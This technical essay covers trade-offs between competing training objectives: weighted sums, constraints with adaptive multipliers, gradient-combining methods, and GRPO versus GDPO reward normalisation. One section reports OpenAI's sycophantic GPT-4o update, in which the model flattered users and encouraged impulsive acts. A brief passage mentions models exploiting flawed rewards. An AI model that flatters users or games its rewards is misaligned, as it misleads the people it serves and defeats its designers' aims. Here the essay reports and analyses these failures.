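*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) uses a one-variable problem to show how a fixed weight can fail. The task is to minimise the loss $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ no greater than a limit $\varepsilon$. As $x$ increases, the loss falls and $\sin x$ rises, so the best permitted point is where $\sin x = \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is $x = \pi/6 \approx 0.524$, with a loss of 0.866.

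A designer using a weighted sum would replace the limit with a penalty of weight $c$ and minimise

$$P_c(x) = \cos x + c\sin x.$$

The slope of $P_c$ at $\pi/6$ is zero only if $c = \tan(\pi/6) \approx 0.577$. This value is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the problem, the rate at which the best cost would fall if the designer relaxed the limit. Even with this weight, the wanted point is a maximum of the weighted sum along $x$, because the second derivative of $P_c$, $-\cos x - c\sin x$, is negative. With $c = 0.577$, the sum is 1.155 at $\pi/6$, compared with 1 at $x = 0$ and 0.577 at $x = \pi/2$.

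No other weight works either, because the minimum is always at one end of the interval, where $P_c(0) = 1$ and $P_c(\pi/2) = c$. Any weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is 0 and the cost is at its highest. Changing the weight from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore moves the solution from violating the limit to satisfying it by far more than necessary.

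With gradient descent, the outcome also depends on the starting point. The weighted sum peaks at $x = \arctan c$, and descent moves away from the peak on either side. With $c = 0.577$, the peak is at about 0.52, so a start at 0.50 leads to 0 and a start at 0.55 leads to $\pi/2$.

On a plot of $\cos x$ against $\sin x$, the achievable points form a quarter circle centered on the origin. Every point on it is Pareto optimal, but the arc bulges away from the origin. The lower-left part of its convex envelope is therefore the straight line between its two ends, and minimizing a weighted sum can reach only those ends.

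### Linear networks with too few hidden units

The cosine was chosen to make weighted sums fail, but Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that even very simple networks can have dented fronts. Their network has two linear layers and predicts $k$ quantities from the same input $x$. A shared layer $W$ turns the input into $q$ hidden values, and a separate head $a_i$ for each task combines these into the prediction $x^\top W a_i$. Each task's loss is its squared error. The network can give every task its best linear prediction at once if $q \ge k$, but with fewer hidden values than tasks, improving one prediction can mean worsening another.

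Suppose there is one hidden unit. It assigns a number to each training example, and each head can only rescale this list of numbers. Let $s$ be the list, scaled to length 1, and let $\hat y_i$ be the list of best linear predictions for task $i$. With the best rescaling, the hidden unit reduces the squared error on task $i$ by

$$\langle \hat y_i, s\rangle^2$$

compared with predicting zero. The sign of the inner product does not matter, because a head can multiply by a negative number. Before squaring, the possible combinations of the $k$ inner products form the surface of an ellipsoid. Squaring folds the parts with different signs over one another, which produces $2^{k-1}$ surfaces that can meet along creases.

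A weighted sum can select a point only if a plane touches the achievable set there without cutting into it. At a smooth point of a surface, that plane must be the tangent plane. At a crease, where two surfaces meet at an angle, the surfaces have different tangent planes, so no single plane meets this condition. Hu and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement". No weights can select a Pareto optimum on such a crease.

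Suppose there are three tasks, each $\hat y_i$ has length 1, and the inner product of each pair is −0.2. The hidden unit can reduce all three errors by 0.36 each. This balanced solution is Pareto optimal, because no other choice is at least as good on every task and better on one. But with equal weights, the network can achieve a higher average reduction of 0.4, for example with reductions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The tasks are symmetric, so when the weights are unequal, the larger reductions can go to the tasks with larger weights, which gives a weighted average of at least 0.4. The balanced solution's weighted average is always 0.36, so it does not minimize any weighted sum of the losses.

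Hu and colleagues give a condition that determines whether weights can reach the whole front. With one hidden unit, there must be a way to reverse the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. This is impossible in the example above, since reversing any one task makes two pairs positive but leaves the third negative. With $k-1$ hidden units, the same test applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. The condition is always sufficient, but the proof that it is necessary relies on two technical assumptions about the front, which are not needed when there are three tasks. Hu and colleagues do not analyse widths between 1 and $k-1$. If the best predictions are random, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

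They also tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting robot arm torques from position, velocity and acceleration. They chose three torques that fail the condition and trained a network with one hidden unit under 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. Two optimisers that search for steps that lower every loss reached more balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

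One remedy is to randomise between networks. A system that uses one network with probability $t$ and another otherwise has expected losses on the straight line between theirs, which fills in any dent in the front. In the three-model example, tossing a fair coin between the two extreme models gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), better than the balanced model on both losses. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with policies that can randomise freely, the front of average returns has no dents, because expected returns are linear on the convex polytope of occupancy measures. But each use of the coin-tossing system still gets one of the extreme models, so randomising doesn't help a designer who wants every answer to be balanced.

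### How much the gaps matter in larger networks

The main reply to these results is that modern networks have plenty of capacity. Hu and colleagues themselves show that a two-layer ReLU network with $nk$ hidden units can fit every label of $k$ tasks on $n$ examples. All the training losses can then be zero together, so the front is a single point and any positive weights will select it. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, saw something close to this on CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Training on the plain sum of losses without regularisation quickly brought the training loss on every attribute close to its lowest possible value. They concluded that the main difficulty was overfitting, not minimising the training objective.

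Kurin and colleagues also compared the plain sum, where every weight is 1, with specialised methods that change how the tasks' gradients combine at each step. They used three image benchmarks and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum once they had added standard regularisation and, for the robot tasks, stabilised training and rescaled the rewards. The specialised methods were often much slower, and on the 50 robot tasks three of them took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. The authors do not rule out settings where the plain sum does worse, and they had limited computing power for tuning.

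Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, examined a case where the losses did conflict. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, keeping the models small to make the conflict worse. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to changing the loss weights, and tuned the learning rate for each share. The specialised methods reached trade-offs on the same curve as the weighted sums. In most runs, the loss weights that these methods set automatically hardly changed during training. Enlarging the model from 120 million to 187 million parameters improved the whole curve.

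The two teams disagree about whether the weights need tuning. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were still good enough, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the labelling loss less than 20% of the weight. Xin's team also warns that many published gains from specialised methods may come from poor tuning of the baseline. When they simulated searches over only three learning rates, the choice of rates caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed.

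These results don't contradict the theorem about linear networks, because the experiments compare weighted sums with other practical methods and not with the true front, which is unknown for networks of this size. If every method missed a balanced solution, it would not appear in the results. Ranking methods by average score makes such a solution even harder to notice, because a point in a dent in the front never has the lowest average loss. Kurin and colleagues reported average accuracy on CelebA, so the separate French and Chinese losses in the translation study are a better test. Hu and colleagues accept those measurements but note that the accompanying theory covers only convex losses, so it cannot explain why weighted sums did so well.

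More recent evidence is also mixed. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with Mahapatra and Rajan's method, which searches for the point on the front where the losses have a chosen ratio. On a task of reducing bias in a classifier, the two gave similar fronts, though the ratio method needed fewer settings to cover much of the front. *Harmony Harness* (2026) optimised the software around a language-model agent for two objectives at once. On one benchmark, only two versions were on the front early in the search, and by the end a single version was best on both objectives, which left no trade-offs for a weighted sum to miss. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums perform well in practice and identifies the computation needed to find good weights, usually several training runs, as the main open problem.

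The front on test data can also look quite different from the front in training. When Xin and colleagues trained on 41 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones, the training losses showed a clear trade-off between the languages, but on test data one mixture of roughly 30% and 70% was best for both.

### Conflicts that capacity does not remove

Extra capacity helps when tasks share a network that is too small for all of them, but not when two loss terms are minimised by different outputs for the same input. Suppose one term is $p^2$ and the other is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the network's output on some input. No network, however large, can make both zero. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted sum is lowest at $p = 1-w$, so in this case changing $w$ does control the trade-off.

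The same is true more generally if the network is flexible enough to give any output on each training input, and every loss is convex in the outputs. The problem is then convex in the outputs, even though it is not convex in the parameters. Enough capacity can therefore remove the non-convex parts of a front and still leave a trade-off. The trade-off between a language model's reward and its KL penalty is an example. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of answers and the KL divergence is convex in them, so for a sufficiently flexible model we can reach any point on the front by choosing the penalty's weight.

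Ramirez and colleagues built a small classification task with a conflict of this kind. The data are 400 points in two dimensions, split evenly between classes 0 and 1, and the average predicted probability of class 0 must be at least 70%. A linear classifier trained without this requirement was 99.75% accurate, and its average predicted probability of class 0 was 50%. Meeting the requirement reduced the accuracy to 84.25%.

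Some of that drop is due to the linear classifier. Even if every class 0 point receives a probability of 100%, the class 1 points must average 40% to bring the overall average to 70%. A more flexible classifier could give each class 1 point exactly 40% and still label every point correctly. But it could not be confident about them, so its training loss, the average negative log-probability of the right class, would remain well above zero.

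### Constraints with adaptive multipliers

If a requirement has a definite threshold, Ramirez and colleagues argue, designers should write it as a constraint: minimise $f(\theta)$ subject to $g(\theta) \le \varepsilon$. One way to train under a constraint is to keep the weighted sum but let the weight on $g$ change during training. This weight is a multiplier $\lambda$, which usually starts at zero, and each step updates it before the parameters:

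$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta_\lambda\,(g(\theta_t) - \varepsilon)\},$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla f(\theta_t) + \lambda_{t+1}\nabla g(\theta_t)\big).$$

While $g$ is above the limit, the multiplier grows and training puts more emphasis on reducing $g$. Once $g$ is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks and the emphasis returns to $f$. Setting $\eta_\lambda = 0$ keeps the weight fixed.

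The designer now chooses $\varepsilon$, which is in the same units as the requirement, instead of a weight whose effect is hard to predict. It is also harder to weaken a requirement unnoticed, because raising a stated limit openly changes what the system must do, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

On the 70% task, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values, from 0 to 100, both as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. The adaptive method met the target with all but the five smallest step sizes, for which the multiplier grew too slowly. None of the fixed weights met it closely.

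| Method | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight, 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Fixed weight, 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Adaptive multiplier | 70.0% | 84.3% |

This shows that the adaptive method is easier to tune, but it doesn't rule out solving the task with fixed weights. The multiplier settled at 1.83, and the authors acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a fixed weight that works.

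In a second experiment, a network for recognising handwritten digits could use at most half its connections. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs, while earlier work had met the same limit in one run with a constraint, which saved computing time. Using fewer connections than the limit allowed barely affected training accuracy, which was above 99.9% at every weight tried, including one that left only 25% of the connections active. The adaptive updates added about 5% to the running time of the 70% task and under 2% to that of the digit network.

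The cosine problem shows why an adaptive multiplier may not be enough. Even with the correct multiplier of 0.577, the desired solution, $x = \pi/6$, is a maximum of the weighted sum, so gradient descent moves away from it. Plain updates oscillate around the solution or get stuck at an end of the interval. Ramirez and colleagues fix this by adding a damping term to the multiplier, proportional to the current violation. This affects $x$ in the same way as adding a squared penalty, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\sin x - \varepsilon)^2$, to the sum. At $\pi/6$, the penalty changes the second derivative from −1.155 to $-1.155 + 0.75\rho$, so any $\rho$ above about 1.54 turns the maximum into a local minimum. With strong enough damping, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

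Squared penalties can also work without a multiplier. Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, minimise the main loss plus

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_i \max\{0,\ g_i(\theta)\}^2,$$

where $g_i$ is positive only if constraint $i$ is violated. They solve the problem repeatedly with larger and larger $\tau$, starting each round from the previous solution. In the cosine example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\tau = 10$ gives $x \approx 0.61$ and $\tau = 100$ gives 0.53, close to the correct 0.524. Unlike a fixed linear penalty, the squared one vanishes once the constraint holds, so it gives no reason to go further. The authors apply a separate constraint to each training example, for instance a limit on how much a hidden watermark may distort each medical image. A constraint on the average, as in the 70% task, would allow severe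 distortion in a few images if the rest made up for it. They prove that the method converges to points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, under assumptions that include a bound on the noise in the gradients. Such points need not be the best solutions overall.

Constraints can also produce a range of trade-offs. Lin and colleagues divided the space of losses into sectors and restricted each training run to one of them. On the synthetic problem where 100 random weightings had failed, 10 of these runs gave solutions spread along the front.

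All of these methods have drawbacks. Training can oscillate or diverge, and small batches give noisy estimates of the violation, which make the multiplier fluctuate. Damping adds settings to tune. If no network can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier keeps growing, though the designer can at least detect the problem from this growth. The designer must also know what threshold is acceptable, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend ordinary penalties for preferences that have no natural threshold. Constraints also do not help with aims that the designer has not expressed as a measurable quantity.

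Both teams also warn that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data. A network can keep the distortion below the limit on every training image but exceed it on an image from a different scanner. Fixed penalties have the same weakness. A stated limit gives the designer something definite to check on new inputs, but the multiplier adjusts only to violations during training.

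## How gradient updates combine competing losses and rewards

Two losses with equal weights rarely have equal influence on training. At each step, SGD moves the parameters against the weighted sum of the losses' gradients, so the loss with the larger gradient affects the step more, and gradients in opposing directions partly cancel. The sizes and directions of the gradients change throughout training, while the weights usually stay fixed.

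### Two gradients in conflict

Suppose a network has two parameters, and at their current values the gradients of two losses are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-3, 3)$. If the parameters move a small distance along $-d$, loss $i$ falls at the rate $g_i \cdot d$.

With equal weights, $d$ is the sum of the gradients, $(-2, 3)$. The second loss then falls at a rate of 15, while the first rises at a rate of 2. The step lowers the total as steeply as possible, but its direction depends mostly on the second loss, whose gradient is about four times as long. At this point, both losses would fall only if the first had between three and six times the weight of the second, and that range shifts as the parameters change.

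The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses new weights at every step. As Mahapatra and Rajan describe it, MGDA moves against the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$d = \beta g_1 + (1-\beta) g_2, \qquad \beta \in [0,1] \text{ chosen to minimise } \lVert d \rVert^2.$$

Here $\beta = 0.84$ and $d = (0.36, 0.48)$, so both losses fall at a rate of 0.36. In any other direction of the same length, at least one loss would fall more slowly.

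PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, edits the gradients before adding them. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, counts two gradients as conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90°. PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2.$$

This gives $g_1' = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the same operation on the other gradient gives $g_2' = (0, 3)$. Their sum is $(0.5, 3.5)$, which lowers the first loss at a rate of 0.5 and the second at a rate of 9. Each loss falls half as fast as it would if the step followed only that loss's gradient. PCGrad has stopped the first loss from rising, but the second still falls 18 times as fast.

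*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad, unlike MGDA, has no clear objective at each step, and that its convergence guarantee covers only two convex losses. PCGrad also works well in practice only if it applies the projections in random order, which suggests, according to the paper, that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

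These methods also change the effect of the designer's weights, so that raising the weight on a loss can slow progress on it. Suppose the designer multiplies the second loss by 10 to emphasise it. Its gradient becomes $(-30, 30)$, and MGDA now moves against approximately $(0.484, 0.500)$. The first loss and the enlarged second loss both fall at a rate of 0.484, so the original second loss falls at only 0.048, compared with 0.36 before.

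### Points with no common descent direction

MGDA stops when some weighted average of the gradients is zero. No small step can then lower every loss to first order, and such a point is called *Pareto stationary*. Many points with very different trade-offs can satisfy this condition.

For the losses $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, with one parameter $x$, lowering one loss raises the other when $x$ is between 0 and 1, so every point in that interval is Pareto stationary. Gradient descent on the plain sum reaches $x = 0.5$ from any start. MGDA reaches 0 if it starts at −1, reaches 1 if it starts at 2, and does not move if it starts at 0.1. PCGrad would also stay at 0.1, because the two gradients are exactly opposed and projection reduces both to zero. In these MGDA and PCGrad examples, the trade-off depends on the starting point, which usually has nothing to do with the designer's preferences.

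A designer who wants the balanced solution has to move $x$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises $x^2$ from 0.01 to 0.25. A method that must lower every loss at every step cannot make this move. Mahapatra and Rajan's method, which searches for a solution with a chosen ratio of losses, therefore allows controlled increases in some losses so it can move along the Pareto front. On a non-convex landscape, a Pareto-stationary point may not be on the front, since a distant setting could make every loss lower.

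*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* reports that PCGrad substantially improves learning, but Kurin and colleagues found that such methods had no consistent advantage over a well-tuned plain sum of the losses. Preventing conflict between gradients at each step may help little if a temporary rise in one loss does no lasting harm.

### Summed rewards in group-relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning for language models often adds another operation between the stated weights and the update. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and scores them. It converts the score $r_j$ of answer $j$ into an *advantage*, which measures how the answer compares with the others in its group:

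$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Each token, or piece of text, in the answer receives this advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones, and a clipping rule limits the change from any one batch. Comparing answers within the group removes the need for a separate network to predict rewards. Developers usually add up multiple rewards and apply the formula to the total.

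Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *GDPO* that standardizing total rewards across answers loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same advantages, and so do totals of 0 and 2, because the gap and the standard deviation both double. An answer that scores higher than the other on both rewards therefore gets no stronger an update than one that scores higher on only one.

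Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. The pair with totals 0 and 2 now gets advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, while the other two pairs keep −0.71 and 0.71 because their answers differ on just one reward. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so they do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

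*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a related point for rewards that can take any value. If the rewards are summed first, an answer's advantage depends on its rewards only through their total, given the other answers in the group. Two answers in a group with equal totals therefore get the same advantage, even if their strengths are very different. A designer who values the sum should want this, so it is a flaw only if the sum does not express what the designer wants.

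GDPO also changes the relative weights of the rewards. Dividing reward $k$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in the group has the same effect as changing its weight from $w_k$ to $w_k/\sigma_k$. For a yes-or-no reward, $\sigma_k$ is smallest when nearly all the answers get the same reward. In a group of 16, a reward earned by 1 or 15 of the answers gets about twice the effective weight of one earned by half of them.

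This can work against the more important reward. Suppose that a designer rewards correct answers and short answers equally, and a model gives four answers:

| Answer | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Correct but long | 1 | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

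GDPO discourages the correct but long answer more than either wrong answer, because only one answer failed on length while two failed on correctness. Under the designer's stated weights, the three answers score the same. GDPO's finer distinctions between answers are therefore not necessarily ones the designer would make.

### Tests on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, language models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools, sampling four answers per question. They received one reward of 0 or 1 for following the required format and another between −3 and 3 for making the correct call. On a standard benchmark, averaged over five training runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The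 larger model showed smaller differences, with accuracy of 40.9% under GDPO and 39.2% under GRPO, and correct formatting of 82.2% and 81.6%.

They also tried a simpler fix, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This also distinguishes totals of 0 and 2 from totals of 0 and 1, but the smaller model never learned the format and scored 0% on it, so preserving that distinction is not enough. GDPO also puts the two rewards on the same scale, whereas the raw correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's. The experiment does not separate the effect of equal scales from the effect of finer-grained advantages.

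In the mathematics experiments, three models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in four and tied in one. GDPO's largest lead in accuracy over GRPO was on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training. The other two models also lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, so GDPO reduced the drop in accuracy that came with shorter answers but did not eliminate it.

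For code, the rewards covered the share of tests passed, the length of the response and whether the program ran without errors. With only the first two rewards, GDPO had higher pass rates than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by between 1.1 and 3.3 percentage points. With all three, the pass rates were about the same, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer faulty programs. On the CodeContests benchmark, the share of overlong responses was 15.8% with GDPO and 19.3% with GRPO, and the share of faulty programs was 2.5% with GDPO and 3.9% with GRPO.

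### Easy rewards and conditioned rewards

In the mathematics runs, the models learned to write short answers long before they became more accurate. Under both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness initially fell. Liu and colleagues then tested whether reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.25, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1, would help a 7-billion-parameter model put correctness first.

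They also tried a *conditioned reward*, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of AIME answers that exceeded the limit. Before training, this was 85.6%.

| Weight on length | GRPO, plain reward | GDPO, plain reward | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
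| 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

With the plain reward, the model almost always stayed within the length limit, even when the weight on length was cut to a quarter of its original value. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one reward is much easier than the other, a model tends to pursue the easier one whatever weights the designer assigns. Their figures suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight on length fell, so the weight had some effect on the trade-off, though it affected length far less than a designer would expect.

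The GRPO formula suggests one reason why lowering a reward's weight can have little effect. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the total rewards within the group differ only by the length reward multiplied by its weight $w$. The gaps between totals and their standard deviation are both proportional to $w$, so $w$ cancels when GRPO divides one by the other, and a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO applies its weights after this division, so they do not cancel within a group. Its later rescaling across the batch can still undo much of the reduction in weight if few other rewards vary.

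A conditioned length reward removes this signal because it is zero for every wrong answer. At equal weights, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% for GDPO, above the 55.4% the model scored before training, and from 50.2% to 53.3% for GRPO. Changing the weight on length also had more effect, although for GDPO on AIME nearly all the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

Conditioning the brevity reward on correctness changes the training objective to express a priority that a weighted sum expressed poorly. But it also removes any pressure towards brevity on wrong answers, which probably accounts for much of the increase in overlong answers. Both rewards now depend on the correctness check, so the model loses credit for both correctness and brevity when the checker wrongly rejects an answer.

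Which reward is easier to learn depends on the task. *SAW* (2026) reports tool-calling runs, using GRPO with equal weights, in which correctness levelled off early while the format reward was still changing.

### Later tests of separate normalisation

Before GDPO, *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO could optimise one objective at the expense of others. Like GDPO, it proposed adjusting rewards by their variability, in this case by reweighting them according to their variances. It reported better results than GRPO on simple decision problems, machine translation and instruction following.

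Several teams have since reported gains from GDPO on new tasks. Ye and colleagues at Apple applied it to image captioning with rewards for accuracy, coverage and style, and found that it outperformed GRPO. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained models to answer questions about images and reported that accuracy improved by 2% on average.

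Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, give more direct evidence about unequal scales. They trained models without using known answers, rewarding agreement among sampled answers and the model's confidence in its own text. When they combined the two rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. Normalising each reward separately helped, but the model still exploited the flawed rewards and degenerated at around step 240. Training stayed stable for the full 340 steps only after they added a penalty on a small set of influential tokens.

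A comparison by the developers of a rival method was less favourable. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write code. They measured the share of problems the models solved at the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
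| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at the largest size. CorrGRPO keeps the designer's sum of rewards and changes only its divisor, which it computes from the correlations between rewards instead of their raw variances, so answers with equal totals still receive equal advantages. If these findings hold up, a method can get good results without giving such answers different advantages, but independent teams have yet to repeat the comparison.

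*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, is the report most critical of GDPO. It describes four variants of GDPO, none of which beat the team's existing method of giving secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. The report attributes the failure of the basic version, which used five rewards, to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal. The four-answer example above shows that such dilution can happen. But the report's evidence is a brief summary of the team's own logs. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so faulty implementation may explain part of the failure. The report's advice to make secondary rewards depend on correctness agrees with Liu and colleagues' results on conditioned rewards.

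*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to assist caregivers, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. Even if a designer gives safety a larger weight, a large enough gain on the other four rewards could outweigh a loss in safety.

Dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. GDPO divides every reward by its standard deviation, so a noisy reward that barely varies could have an outsized effect on the update.

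### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy partly to how the company had combined its reward signals.

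OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably added to the problem, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

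A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a training method normalises the total reward, as GRPO does, and a developer adds a second signal that varies as much as the first but independently of it. The standard deviation of the total rises by a factor of about 1.41, so a given difference in the first signal changes the advantage by only 71% as much as before. This is one possible mechanism, but OpenAI does not name its algorithm, its primary signal or the weights it used.

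OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to training.

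OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" but compared the longer account to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

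Outsiders could observe the flattery and the withdrawal of the update, but they cannot directly check OpenAI's explanation. Testing it would require training the same update without the new reward, or with a smaller weight on it, and measuring sycophancy in each version. The memory and data changes would also have to be varied separately. OpenAI reports no such comparison and calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" in which the changes "may have played a part". Its admissions that it lacked a sycophancy test and overrode its testers' doubts are more credible than the diagnosis because they reflect badly on the company. But they do not establish which reward caused the change, or whether restoring the balance of weights would have prevented it.

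## Whether gradient training reaches low loss on a non-convex landscape

Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that weights were still moving long distances through flat regions after the loss seemed to have settled. This is evidence against the common explanation that training misses its target because descent on a non-convex landscape ends in a bad local minimum. Lipton noted that deep learning researchers often described finished models this way. Training does sometimes stall, but in the best-understood cases the cause is a gradient too weak to follow rather than a bad local minimum.

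### Leaving a saddle

The two-parameter network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ shows that a non-convex landscape need not contain any bad minimum. Halving its loss removes some factors of 2:

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

The loss is still zero along the curve $ab = 1$ and the origin is still a saddle, but the loss there is now ½. The slopes in $a$ and $b$ are $(ab-1)b$ and $(ab-1)a$, so the origin is the only point off the curve where both are zero.

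Near the origin the loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} - ab$, so a gradient step with step size $\eta$ multiplies $a+b$ by $1+\eta$ and $a-b$ by $1-\eta$. Any small push that makes $a+b$ non-zero therefore grows exponentially. Starting from $a = b = 0.01$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the loss is still 0.47 after 30 steps but 0.002 after 60.

With small steps, training converges to the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line $a+b=0$, and a random start has zero probability of landing there. Random batches would not move a run off that line, because every example's gradient keeps $a+b$ at zero. Avoiding the saddle therefore requires a random start or noise added to the parameters.

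### Theorems about linear and very wide networks

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for linear networks of any depth trained with squared error, as in the toy model, every local minimum is global and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle. The theorem needs mild conditions on the data, such as non-redundant inputs and no more outputs than inputs. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extended the result, under its own conditions, to any convex differentiable loss, and showed that the result can fail if the loss is not differentiable.

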